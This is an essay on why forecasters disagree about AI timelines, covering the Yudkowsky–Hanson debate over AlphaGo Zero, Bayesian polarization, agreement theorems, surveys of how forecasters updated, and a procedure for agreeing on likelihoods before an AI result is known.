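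People often accuse each other of moving the goalposts, or replacing a standard once AI has met it. Replacing a standard can be reasonable. A tiny specialised model's 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2 was a real reason to trust that test less as a measure of general ability. The replacement looks less reasonable if the person applies the new objection only to unwelcome results, or doesn't change their forecast at all. If someone said a test would separate real intelligence from imitation and a machine then passes it, the result should count to some extent against their view of AI as well as against the test.

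### What AlphaGo Zero showed about fast takeoff

In October 2017, DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, took it as evidence in an argument with the economist Robin Hanson that had begun in 2008 (*AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, 2017). Yudkowsky expected that a single AI system might improve itself so quickly, within weeks or even hours, that it would leave the rest of the world behind, which the two men called "foom". Hanson expected progress to come from many firms sharing many small improvements, so that no single project would get far ahead.

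AlphaGo Zero used no human games, had a simpler design than its predecessors and reached superhuman strength in three days. Yudkowsky took this to show that a good design could replace centuries of human knowledge. He understood Hanson to be relying on the need for such knowledge as a barrier to sudden gains. One laboratory had also pulled ahead without needing parts from a large market of suppliers. In about two years, computer Go had gone from never seriously threatening a professional to far surpassing all of them, without any AI improving itself.

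Hanson replied that AlphaGo Zero was one more simple general tool, like sorting methods and linear regression, and that AI with abilities as broad as an economy's would need a great many more such tools. He had made a similar argument in *How Different AGI Software*, in response to Yudkowsky's claim that progress in Go had confirmed his predictions. Hanson argued there that a Go program has about the range of an ordinary software product, and that small teams often make sudden gains on one product. He also said he would be persuaded by a dataset of software projects that showed some class of AI programs making unusually large and general leaps.

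Neither man had predicted the result. Yudkowsky admits that he wouldn't have predicted AlphaGo, the program's earlier version, and that he lost money betting against the speed of its gains. He says reality was more extreme than his own position. That explanation could be valid. If such rapid progress had a 10% chance under his view and a 2% chance under Hanson's, the result would favour his view by a factor of 5, even though it surprised them both. But Yudkowsky himself judged how likely the result was under Hanson's view, after the event, and Hanson didn't accept that judgement. Yudkowsky also doesn't discuss what he would have concluded had he won his bet, though slow progress in Go should have favoured Hanson if fast progress favoured him.

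Hanson's reply has a similar weakness. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a review of their predictions from 2008 to 2013, quotes him citing the victory of IBM's quiz-playing system Watson as a sign that AI succeeds by integrating many small contributions. He gave new designs little credit. If one narrow system built from many parts was evidence for his view, another narrow system that succeeded after its designers removed most of the parts should be evidence against it. He could fairly call both pieces of evidence weak.

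AlphaGo Zero seems to be moderate evidence about the value of stored human knowledge and much weaker evidence about whether one project could outrun the world economy. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* supports treating these questions separately. It judges each prediction by whose followers later events would have surprised more. Yudkowsky did better on Cyc, a huge hand-built database of facts that Hanson had thought promising. Hanson did better on how easily AI projects can share improvements and on computing power, which mattered far more than Yudkowsky expected. The reviewer gives Hanson a slight edge overall, but found it painful to extract clear predictions from the 700 pages of their debate. One commenter objected that Hanson wouldn't have agreed with some of the review's interpretations.

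Yudkowsky did two things that make biased readings easier to catch. Hanson's position now seemed to depend on the assumption that real-world knowledge is very hard for AI to learn quickly, and Yudkowsky proposed writing that assumption down and watching for evidence against it. He had also corrected himself publicly the year before. In Yudkowsky (2016), *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo’s Wins*, he interpreted AlphaGo's early victories over a champion, then added a note that its loss in the fourth game had at least partly invalidated his interpretation.

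### Whether a predictable shift can be rational

Conservation of expected evidence implies that nobody can rationally expect their own forecast to move in a particular direction, but people often do. The philosopher G. A. Cohen, choosing between Oxford and Harvard in 1961, could foresee that studying at Oxford would probably lead him to accept a philosophical distinction that most students at Harvard rejected. Similarly, someone about to join an AI company might expect their timelines to get shorter.

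Dorst (2023) argues in *Rational Polarization* that predictable shifts in opinion can be rational. He agrees that standard Bayesian models, including the one by Jern and colleagues, rule them out. In that model, two people may move apart after seeing mixed evidence, but neither can expect in advance to move in a particular direction. To allow for predictable shifts, Dorst drops the assumption that a rational person always knows what it is rational to believe. He calls evidence *ambiguous* when a person should be unsure what to make of it.

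In his example, Haley has seven seconds to decide whether the blanks in a string such as P_A_ET can be filled in to make a word. A coin toss determines whether she gets a solvable puzzle, so she starts out 50% confident that there is a word. If there is one, she finds it half the time.

Haley finds a word in a quarter of cases and becomes certain. On the standard account, she should otherwise drop to 1/3, because failing to find a word makes it less likely that one exists. The average is 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 1/3 = 50%, as the rule requires. Dorst adds that solvable puzzles contain subtle hints, so when a word exists but Haley misses it, she should be at 2/3, though she can't be sure that she should. This raises the average to 1/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 1/3, or about 58%. Haley can expect to become more confident on average, yet in every case her new opinion is at least as accurate as the standard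 one. Over many puzzles, she can predict that she will become confident that most have solutions.

Something similar could happen when people look for flaws in AI results. Finding a flaw gives clear evidence, while failing to find one leaves people wondering whether they missed one. If someone's existing beliefs make it easier to spot flaws on one side, they may come to favor the other side even if they examine each argument honestly. Dorst thinks this can make some confirmation bias rational.

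*Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization* replies that Dorst gets this result only by being vague about what Haley observes. If she notices hints, she can estimate beforehand how often she would notice them when there is a word and when there isn't, and the average returns to 50%. In Dorst's model, though, the hints are present exactly when there is a word, so if Haley could recognise them, she would already know the answer. The reply accepts that real people break the rule because they can't keep track of every possible observation, but calls this a failure of rationality.

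A commenter illustrates this with a bet, assuming Haley's expected posterior for heads is 52%. The commenter would buy two tickets from her: one for 50 cents that pays $1 if the coin landed heads, and one for 48 cents, delivered after the search, that pays $1 if it landed tails. Together the tickets cost 98 cents and always pay $1, so Haley would lose 2 cents. She can avoid the loss by refusing to sell the second ticket for less than 50 cents, since she currently thinks tails is 50% likely. But then she is declining to rely on the average of her later opinions, which is hard to reconcile with calling the drift rational.

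Dorst may well be right that people's views drift without carelessness at any step, but this makes little practical difference for a published forecast. A forecaster who can foresee the direction of their drift can correct for it, either by changing the forecast now or by trusting their later view less.

### Applying the tests to both camps

Patel's reading seems fairly well reasoned. His timelines were much longer earlier in the year, so he wasn't treating every outcome as a sign that superintelligence was near. His view that AI will become capable of research before ordinary work could let him dismiss every failure at ordinary work, but the one-year limit he puts on it makes that harder.

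Marcus called for explicit symbolic models long before Astra built them, so his claim of vindication isn't hindsight. But being right about the method doesn't justify leaving a timeline unchanged. Anyone who thought AGI was distant partly because AI couldn't build such models should now think it somewhat closer. Marcus can still fairly doubt that the ability is robust if he would count a robust system as evidence for shorter timelines.

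Both camps have incentives. AI companies need investors and recruits who believe that powerful AI is coming soon, and their employees often own shares. Organisations that warn about AI's dangers get attention more easily when the danger seems close. Critics may have audiences that expect scepticism, and academics may have built their careers on methods that the new systems don't use. These incentives don't make anyone's argument wrong, but they do affect how much a listener can learn from their verdict. If a company would announce a new era after any successful release, its announcement has a likelihood ratio close to 1, and so does the disappointment of a critic who has been disappointed by every model so far.

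The number of people who agree can also mislead if they all rely on the same information. *Bayesian Belief Polarization due to Differential Perceptions of Source Independence* (Young, de-Wit and Madsen, 2024) gives the example of newspapers that each have a 20% chance of being wrong. If three people repeat a claim from one newspaper, the chance of error is still 20%, but if each read a different newspaper, the chance that all three papers were wrong is 0.8%. The paper also shows that a Bayesian who hears a group make implausible claims should suspect its members of relying on one another. Each AI camp can therefore come to believe that its own members formed their views independently while the other camp's members relied on one another.

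People who update against their own interests or past positions deserve extra attention. Chollet designed ARC-AGI to expose what AI couldn't do, yet brought his AGI forecast forward after Astra. 80,000 Hours described a senior staff member at an AI company who moved towards longer timelines despite having strong commercial reasons to stay optimistic. Either could still be mistaken, but neither seems to have been looking for a reason to keep their old view.

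## Whether timeline disputes last because of priors or likelihoods

Forecasters have had years of AI releases to learn from, yet their timelines still differ by decades. They may have started with different priors and not yet seen enough evidence to agree, in which case their timelines should converge as results accumulate. Or the disagreement may persist because they assign different likelihoods to the same results, so each new release can push their timelines apart again.

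Suppose four independent results arrive. In the first case below, Anna and Ben start far apart but both use a likelihood ratio of 3 for each result. In the second, they both start at 50%, but Anna uses a ratio of 2 and Ben uses 0.8.

| Results seen | Anna, shared ratio of 3 | Ben, shared ratio of 3 | Anna, own ratio of 2 | Ben, own ratio of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 10% | 50% | 50% |
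| 1 | 92% | 25% | 67% | 44% |
| 2 | 97% | 50% | 80% | 39% |
| 3 | 99% | 75% | 89% | 34% |
| 4 | 99.7% | 90% | 94% | 29% |

In the first case, the gap shrinks from 70 percentage points to about 10. Anna's odds are still 36 times Ben's, but once both think short timelines are very likely, a factor of 36 in odds is only a small difference in probability. In the second case, the gap grows from zero to 65 points.

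Four favourable results in a row is a generous assumption, because some models will fail even if timelines are short. On the test that a model has a 60% chance of passing under short timelines and a 20% chance under long ones, each failure halves the odds of short timelines. If timelines are short, a typical test therefore multiplies the odds by only about 1.5 once failures are counted, and Ben would need around a dozen tests to go from 10% to 90%. If each result had a ratio of just 1.2, he would need 12 favourable ones in a row to reach 50%. A dispute can therefore last for years and still be about priors. To tell whether it is about priors or likelihoods, we need to know whether the ratio between the two people's odds stays the same.

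### When shared evidence guarantees agreement

*Change My View* (Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia, 2026) describes two classic theorems that seem to guarantee agreement. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that two Bayesians who see the same endless sequence of evidence will eventually make nearly identical predictions about future events, provided neither gives zero probability to anything the other considers possible.

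The theorem puts no limit on how long agreement can take. Anna and Ben could disagree until the end of 2030, when the short-timeline hypothesis will be settled anyway, without contradicting the theorem.

The condition is also stricter than it sounds, because it applies to whole sequences of results. Suppose Anna is certain that 60% of releases will set a given kind of record if timelines are short and 30% will if they are long, so her likelihood ratio is 2. Ben is equally certain that the figures are 40% and 50%, so his is 0.8. Over many years, 55% of releases set such a record. Anna becomes almost certain of short timelines because her closest figure is 60%, while Ben becomes almost certain of long ones because his is 50%. Each had ruled out the long-run rates that the other expected, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. If they had allowed for being wrong about the rates, they would have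 noticed that 55% fitted none of their figures.

In 1976, Robert Aumann proved that if two people have the same prior and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal, even if the two have seen different evidence. Common knowledge means that each person knows both probabilities, knows that the other knows them, and so on.

People who have published competing timelines for years don't satisfy all of Aumann's conditions, and the common prior is the most obvious one missing. His notion of a prior covers every background assumption as well as the timeline, so even Anna and Ben's dispute about the benchmark is about priors in his sense. Whether a dispute is about priors or likelihoods therefore has a clear answer only relative to a chosen hypothesis. Here the hypothesis is that timelines are short, and the question is whether people differ mainly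 in how probable they found it to begin with or in how they interpret what has happened since.

### When more evidence doesn't help

*Bayesian Polarization* (Danenberg, 2026) uses a 1949 theorem by Joseph Doob to show when disagreement can be permanent. An observer who gives every possible state of the world some probability will eventually learn the true one, unless another state makes every result exactly as probable as the true state does. More results of the same kind can never distinguish two such states.

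The invented figures for a record at very high cost contain an example. Such a record had the same 20% chance under long timelines with a good benchmark as under short timelines with a bad one. Anna and Ben again start at 50% on timelines, with Anna 80% sure that the benchmark measures ability and Ben 20% sure. Now let them watch a very large number of independent releases:

| Share of releases that set a costly record | What this reveals | Anna's forecast for short timelines | Ben's forecast for short timelines |
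|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Short timelines, and the benchmark measures ability | Near 100% | Near 100% |
| 40% | Long timelines, and the benchmark yields to search | Near 0% | Near 0% |
| 20% | Either long timelines and a good benchmark, or short timelines and a bad one | 20% | 80% |

In the first two rows, the observers learn the disputed assumption along with the timeline, and their disagreement ends. In the last row, they end up 60 points apart, and a million more releases wouldn't change this; only a different kind of evidence could.

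Observers who dispute an assumption will learn whether it is true and converge if each gives the other's view some probability, and if the assumption affects the results in a way that no change of timeline could also produce. Repeated results on one benchmark may meet these conditions, but results from a different benchmark each year probably won't, because each new benchmark raises new doubts about what it measures.

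As Danenberg explains, Daron Acemoglu, Victor Chernozhukov and Muhamet Yildiz (2016) showed that people who are unsure how to interpret evidence can disagree substantially even after an infinite series of signals. Suppose Anna and Ben see enough results to know that AI systems beat 60% of new tests within a year. Anna thinks this rate is three times as probable under short timelines as under long ones, and Ben thinks it is half as probable. If both start at 50% on short timelines, Anna moves to 75% and Ben to 33%. They stay there because further results only confirm the rate, which counts as a single piece of evidence.

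More surprisingly, they found that this can happen even when the uncertainty about likelihoods is tiny. If Anna and Ben are each nearly sure what rate to expect, and a rate appears that neither expected, they have to compare two very small probabilities. People can easily differ by a large factor over how small such probabilities are.

Danenberg shows that two people can move apart permanently on every issue at once, whereas earlier models of lasting polarisation usually needed a side issue, like the quality of a benchmark. In the paper's example, one person leans liberal on both economic and immigration policy, and another leans conservative on both. They learn only that the right policies on the two issues are either both liberal or both conservative. The first person's confidence in the liberal position rises from 62.5% to 75% on each issue, while the second person's falls from 37.5% to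 25%. The same could happen if AI forecasters learned that the automation of AI research and of office work will arrive together or not at all. Enthusiasts would become more confident that both will arrive, and sceptics would become less confident.

This divergence is limited when the only uncertainty is about a single quantity, like an arrival date. Danenberg cites a 2013 proof by Baliga, Hanany and Klibanoff that if two people share the same likelihoods and one already expects earlier dates, no shared result can make that person's forecast earlier at every cut-off and the other's later at every cut-off. They can still move in opposite directions at one cut-off. In the earlier example of a year of moderate progress, Anna's chance of arrival by 2030 fell from 50% to 30%, but her chance of "after 2040 or never" also fell, from 10% to 3%.

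Greenblatt thought the progress of 2025 counted against the very shortest timelines, but he also saw a reasonable case that it should raise the chance of fully automated AI research by 2033, because it strengthened the fast trend that METR had measured. He thought other considerations outweighed this, but the same result can still favour short timelines on one definition and count against them on another.

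### How forecasters moved

The longest individual record comes from Kokotajlo and Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists their median dates for AGI, meaning AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The last row applies the shift of about a year and a half that the group reported in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

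| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| Early 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Both men moved their forecasts later during 2025 and earlier in 2026. They moved them slightly earlier again in August 2026, and much further in November, after METR estimated how fast Anthropic was progressing. Lifland and colleagues then gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

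The disagreement between Lifland and Kokotajlo also shrank. Lifland expected to wait about five times as long as Kokotajlo in 2021, but less than twice as long by January 2026. This looks much more like the first case in the opening table than the second, although the two are colleagues who built a forecasting model together.

Kokotajlo and Lifland once moved their forecasts in opposite directions, which brought them closer together. In February 2025, Kokotajlo moved his median from 2027 to 2028, mainly because an argument that Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic had been developing convinced him. The argument starts from benchmark scores and estimates how long it will take to close the remaining gaps between benchmarks and real work. Lifland turned it into one of two models whose outputs helped move his own median earlier, from 2032 to 2031. An argument that favours dates around 2028 leads someone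 who expected AGI sooner to push their forecast back and someone who expected it later to bring theirs forward, even if they agree completely about the argument. Sceptics and enthusiasts who respond differently to steady progress may likewise agree about the evidence but start from different forecasts.

The reasons they gave also show that forecasts don't change only in response to AI releases. Lifland attributed one change partly to spending time around people with shorter timelines, and another partly to corrections in his own model. The group also complained that several newspapers had exaggerated how much its forecast had slipped by comparing its old *most likely* year with a new *median*.

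The forecasting site Metaculus, which combines predictions from many users, followed a similar path. Around 2023, The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported a median of January 2026 for "weakly general" AI, about 25 years earlier than the site had forecast in early 2020. By December 2024, the median in Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* had moved to December 2026, and by mid-2026 to September 2027. The date moved 20 months later in total, while the expected wait fell from about three years to little more than one. Some of this drift is automatic, because any median date moves later as time passes without the event happening.

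Metaculus also has a more demanding question about the first general AI system. A copy of that page at Longterm Wiki gives a median of September 2032 in March 2026. A few months later, the median on Metaculus was November 2030. Both figures are medians for a changing group of users, so they don't show which direction individual users moved.

FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor* (2026) compares named forecasters who published at least two precise forecasts. Between 2023 and early 2025, most moved their forecasts earlier, with Tamay Besiroglu among the exceptions. During 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland, the forecaster Peter Wildeford and Anthropic's Dario Amodei all moved theirs later, and only Benjamin Todd moved his earlier. Everyone who changed their forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. The comparison is limited because it rounds the forecasts to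 four dates, some people's definitions of AGI fit only loosely, as its author admits, and people who regularly publish forecasts probably read each other's.

Ord writes in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that, over the longer term, nearly everyone has shortened their timelines, yet substantial disagreement remains. He cites Helen Toner's observation that "short timelines" once meant 10 to 20 years, which many people now call long. He also notes that Kokotajlo's forecast moved later after 2023 while Erdil's moved earlier. Both were responding to several years of evidence, and their forecasts moved towards each other, whereas opposed likelihood ratios would have widened the gap.

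### People who moved against the average

Medians can hide people who moved the other way. The best individual data come from the Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting competitions). The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports how 264 of them rated AI's importance by 2040, first in mid-2025 and again nine months later. They used a ten-point scale on which credit cards are a 7 and electricity is an 8.

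Experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89. Most people (74%) stayed within one point of their first answer, while 15% rose by more than a point and 11% fell by more than a point. So about four in ten of those who moved by more than a point moved in the opposite direction from the average.

That is much more opposite movement than the named forecasters showed, but it may overstate how often people draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence. The panellists had nine months to read different things. Some would also have given a different answer the second time even if nothing had happened, and the institute's figures don't show which changes were real changes of mind. Finally, the question is about AI's importance, so someone could expect AGI sooner and still lower their answer.

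Experiments on persuasion, such as Guess and Coppock's on the death penalty, have found much less movement in opposite directions. Random assignment isolates the effect of the evidence far better than a panel can. But a study reporting that the death penalty deters crime clearly supports one side, while an expensive record score on an unfamiliar benchmark doesn't. The experiments are good evidence that people rarely respond to unwelcome facts by moving further the other way, but weaker evidence that they agree on what an ambiguous result means.

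Opinion can divide after a shared but ambiguous event. Freeborn and colleagues cite the 2018 US Senate hearing at which Christine Blasey Ford and Brett Kavanaugh testified. In polls, the share of people who believed Ford rose from 32% to 45% and the share who believed Kavanaugh rose from 26% to 33%, while the undecided share fell from 42% to 22%. The polls didn't track individuals, so they can't show whether anyone who already leaned one way became surer. Most of the change could have come from undecided people choosing a side.

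### How much definitions explain

People who disagree about AGI may be answering different questions. Metaculus medians for "weakly general" and "general" AI were about three years apart in mid-2026, which gives a rough measure of how much the definition matters. Definitions can vary even within one document. The Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI for its panel as a system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of non-physical tasks in every such occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A footnote in the same post describes it as beating the *top* human performance on the vast majority of such tasks.

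Some disagreements are about more than wording. In the joint statement published by Asterisk, Narayanan and Kapoor treat AGI as a property of a system together with its environment, while the *AI 2027* team treats it as something a company could build in a laboratory. Agreeing on a list of tasks wouldn't fully settle this difference.

Definitions can't explain the largest gaps. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, a median date of 2050. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey of 421 people taken around the start of 2025. Half of them expected machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. That standard is harder to meet, because it seems to include physical work and allows no extra cost. If definitions were the main cause, the second group should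 have given the later date. The experts' question also required most of the panel to agree that AGI exists, but this is unlikely to account for 20 years. A better explanation is that the second group came mainly from the followers of an AI newsletter and had unusually short timelines to begin with.

Some of the remaining disagreement is about emphasis. When Ord wrote *Broad Timelines*, Kokotajlo's most likely year was 2028, his median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to after 2050. Ord gave transformative AI a median of 2038 and an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years. One person with Ord's forecast might warn that the world could be transformed within a few years, while another might stress that 10 to 20 years is more likely. The forecast supports both statements. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that only about half of the total variation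 in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between people, and the other half came from each person's own uncertainty.

### Whether the rest is priors or likelihoods

Some people who argue about timelines suspect that abstract priors drive even their detailed disagreements. Suppose Ben gives short timelines a 5% chance and hears an argument whose premises, if all true, would guarantee short timelines. To be consistent, he can give the premises at most a 5% chance of all being true. Even if he finds no flaw in the argument, he should still suspect that there is one. This looks like stubbornness to Anna, and the two may disagree about chips, data and coding agents all because of a single prior.

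This is reasonable up to a point, but a good argument should still raise Ben's 5% somewhat, unless he thinks equally good arguments are just as easy to make for false conclusions. One can check by asking Ben about chips or data before he knows which conclusion his answers will support. If he and Anna then agree, their earlier disagreement came from the prior.

In the Epoch AI survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores for 2025 than people who expected them later. Their timelines may have influenced their benchmark predictions, or the reverse. But the two groups were about equally accurate, and the small advantage of those with longer timelines wasn't statistically significant. A year of results therefore gave neither group much reason to concede.

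When two hypotheses predict the same scores, the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and observers stay close to their priors. The best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40.7%, close to the median forecast of 40%, so it does little to settle disputes about timelines.

Results in 2026 were less predictable. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Todd recalls giving AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem by December 2027. The median answer in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers was about 2054. *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) reports that by early March, a January forecast about software tasks was clearly too conservative. Surprises like these carry more information than expected scores, and forecasts moved most after them. Patel's change of mind is one example. As with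 AlphaGo Zero, though, an event that surprises everyone favours only the side that would have found it less surprising.

There is also good evidence that people disagree about likelihoods. According to Epoch AI, one crucial disagreement between Lifland and Erdil is over how well benchmarks track progress towards human-level machines. Someone could predict the same scores as Lifland and still have much longer timelines. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes another dispute, over whether the length of tasks AI can complete will keep doubling at a constant rate or double ever faster.

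That second dispute can put people more than three years apart even if they accept every measurement so far. In May 2026, METR estimated that the best model it had tested could complete software tasks of about three hours with 80% reliability. If automating software engineering requires tasks of a working year, or about 2,000 hours, AI is 9.4 doublings away. It would get there in late 2031 if each doubling takes seven months, in mid-2029 if each takes four months, and in mid-2028 if the first takes four months and each later one is 10% shorter. People who expect different trends will also interpret the next measurement differently, at least until the trends separate clearly enough to rule one out.

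These disputes are mostly about how much a result should count. Erdil's view of benchmarks is a reason for a likelihood ratio closer to 1, and a slower doubling trend still leads to automated coding. Such differences can keep a disagreement going because the person whose ratio is closer to 1 needs many more results to reach the same conclusion. Someone at 10% needs four results to reach 90% if each has a ratio of 3, but about 24 if each has a ratio of 1.2.

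### The closest thing to a direct test

METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot survey that comes close to measuring likelihood ratios. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters for the chance that AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029, and what chance they would give if particular results appeared first. Dividing a person's odds given a result by their original odds gives the likelihood ratio they would use for that result.

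The median expert initially gave the acceleration a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 8%. Both groups then imagined AI that outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The experts' median rose only to 20.5%, while the superforecasters' rose to 18%. These medians imply likelihood ratios of about 1.03 and 2.5. If both groups had used the same ratio, the experts' odds would have stayed almost three times the superforecasters', but they ended up only about 1.2 times as high. Different likelihoods therefore reduced the disagreement here, and neither group's median moved down.

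If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the surveyed experts would consider the acceleration more likely than not, while some superforecasters would remain much more sceptical. Both groups thought above-human scores on RE-Bench's day-long tasks would tell them little. One participant already considered such scores part of the baseline, and another worried that models would be trained to the test. People can thus agree on a likelihood ratio near 1 for different reasons, and might stop agreeing if the benchmark changed.

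On extreme events, such as a disaster on the scale of COVID or energy use doubling within a year, the disagreement looked more like one about priors. The experts' medians were above 18% and the superforecasters' were below 0.5%. Imagining a threefold or even tenfold acceleration raised both groups' estimates by similar proportions, so the gap remained. But the participants' explanations complicate this reading, because the two groups may have imagined different things when they read the same words. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, while the superforecasters were divided about that.

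METR calls these results only suggestive, which seems right for 18 people whose estimates sometimes differed by several orders of magnitude. People also often misjudge how they would react to something that hasn't happened. Still, the pilot shows that either priors or likelihoods can dominate within one group, depending on the question, so a single answer for all timeline disputes is probably wrong.

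### What data would separate the explanations

| Explanation | What should happen after a release | Existing data |
|---|---|---|
| Different priors | Everyone's odds change by about the same factor | METR's pilot, with 18 people and imagined results |
| Different likelihoods | People's odds change by different factors, in a similar pattern each time | The same pilot, plus stated reasons from a few named forecasters |
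| Different definitions | The gap shrinks when everyone answers one precisely worded question | Metaculus questions and expert surveys |

Differences in definitions are easier to study than differences in priors or likelihoods, and the gap between the two surveys suggests that definitions are not the main cause of lasting disputes. To study priors and likelihoods, researchers need the same people's probabilities for a fixed hypothesis before and after a release. A median date isn't enough, because it doesn't show how much probability someone gives to arrival by the end of 2030.

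If researchers also ask in advance how probable the result is, they can work out both likelihoods:

P(E|S) = P(S|E) × P(E) / P(S)

P(E|L) = P(L|E) × P(E) / P(L)

Suppose Ben gives short timelines a 20% chance and a certain result a 10% chance. The result occurs, and he raises his estimate for short timelines to 40%. He has treated the result as 20% likely under short timelines and 7.5% likely under long ones, a ratio of about 2.7. Researchers could compare these figures with the likelihoods he states. If they asked him for those likelihoods before the release, they could also detect hindsight bias.

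There are many forecasts of AI results. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve a Millennium problem by 2040, and Todd has published a much lower figure for 2027. But a forecast of a result is uninformative about timelines unless the same person also gives a timeline forecast before and after the result. Perhaps a dozen people do this regularly in public, usually months apart and with several releases in between.

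Forecasting models are another source of likelihoods, since a model that simulates many futures implies a likelihood for any result. In November, Lifland and colleagues took their existing model and kept only the simulated futures in which AI had already made progress 1.7 times as fast. The median date for AI that could replace human AI researchers became February 2027. The prediction moved later when they added an estimate that the speed-up had been only 1.2 times in May, because this implied slower growth than the model usually produced. Anyone who disagrees with these dates can look for the assumption that produced them. But such a speed-up had less than a 4% chance in even the most aggressive version of the model, so the group also began asking whether the model itself was wrong.

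The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is probably the best place to collect the missing data. The institute already surveys hundreds of people every month, asks them to forecast specific AI results, and has a detailed definition of AGI. So far it has repeated only its question about AI's importance in 2040. It could also ask for the probability of AGI by the end of 2030 shortly before and after a major release, and do the same over a period in which little happened. Comparing the two would show how many people update in opposite directions because of the release and how many would have changed their answers anyway.

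## How two sides can agree on likelihoods before a release

Surveying forecasters before and after a release can show that they interpreted it differently, but it can't stop them from arguing about it. Two sides can have most of that argument beforehand by writing down *pre-agreed likelihoods*, which are likelihoods for each possible outcome that both sides accept before anyone knows the outcome. Neither side needs to change or reveal its forecast.

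### The procedure

1. Fix the two hypotheses, with a date and a standard that both sides accept.
2. Write evidence statements that cover the score, the cost, the test conditions (such as the harness, the number of attempts and any training on similar tasks) and a deadline.
3. List every possible outcome, including failure, so that exactly one of them must occur.
4. Have each side give every outcome a likelihood under each hypothesis. The likelihoods under each hypothesis must add up to 1.
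5. Where the two sides' figures differ, look for the background assumption that explains the difference.
6. Accept one table, or record two.
7. Name a judge to decide which outcome occurred.
8. When the result arrives, have each person multiply the odds they held just before it by the likelihood ratio in the table.

Giving likelihoods under a hypothesis one rejects is probably the hardest part. *Bayesian updating in real life is mostly about understanding your hypotheses*, a post prompted by disputes over AI risk, argues that people can do this only if they understand the hypothesis well enough to imagine living in a world where it is true. An exercise from *Theoretical adversarial collaboration* (McQueen and Müller, 2026) would help. In its template for disputes that experiments can't easily settle, the critic first writes the strongest possible version of the rival theory, and the theory's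 advocate corrects it. Yudkowsky and Hanson did nothing like this before AlphaGo Zero. Anna could do it by describing what AI would look like in 2027 if no expert-level system were coming by 2030, and Ben could correct her description before either of them gives a number.

The evidence statements also need thresholds, such as the price above which a pass no longer counts as cheap. *Students’ motives for restricting academic freedom*, a study that researchers on opposite sides designed together, treats 20% support for restrictions as a problematic level, a figure it calls "necessarily somewhat arbitrary". An arbitrary threshold can work if nobody can change it after seeing the data.

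Besides naming a judge, the two sides need to give the judge a rule to follow. *No Support Beyond Reach* (Chis-Ciure, 2026) separates whether the data are good enough to show which outcome occurred from what that outcome means. In one large test of two theories of consciousness, a predicted pattern of brain activity did not appear, and supporters of one theory replied that only twelve electrodes had covered the relevant area. An AI equivalent would be a record score that a company achieved with its own harness and nobody else could reproduce. The two sides should decide in advance whether such a score counts as a pass.

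*Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) surveyed and interviewed 29 researchers who had taken part in *adversarial collaborations*, studies that scientific opponents design together. Many recommended a neutral arbiter whom both sides trust, and written agreements that work "almost as a contract". One arbiter analysed the data without knowing which experimental condition was which. The judge of an AI result could similarly decide which outcome occurred without seeing the two sides' likelihoods.

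### A worked example

Suppose Anna and Ben choose a test of unfamiliar puzzles that no AI system has passed. To pass, a system must score at least 85% on unpublished tasks by the end of 2027, with an independent organisation running the test on its standard harness. A pass is cheap if each task costs no more than ten times what a person would charge, and costly otherwise. Anything else counts as no pass, including a company's decision not to enter.

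They give the same likelihoods under short timelines but different ones under long timelines:

| Outcome | Both, if short | Anna, if long | Ben, if long | Anna's ratio | Ben's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap pass | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 4.17 | 2.78 |
| Costly pass | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.44 | 1.15 | 0.68 |
| No pass | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.53 |

The two sides would update in opposite directions only if the model passed the test at high cost. When they compare reasons, they find that they disagree about whether expensive search can beat the test. *Generative Adversarial Collaborations* (2024), a guide to such projects in neuroscience, reports that many teams similarly discover that their members had been reading the same evidence as support for opposite positions.

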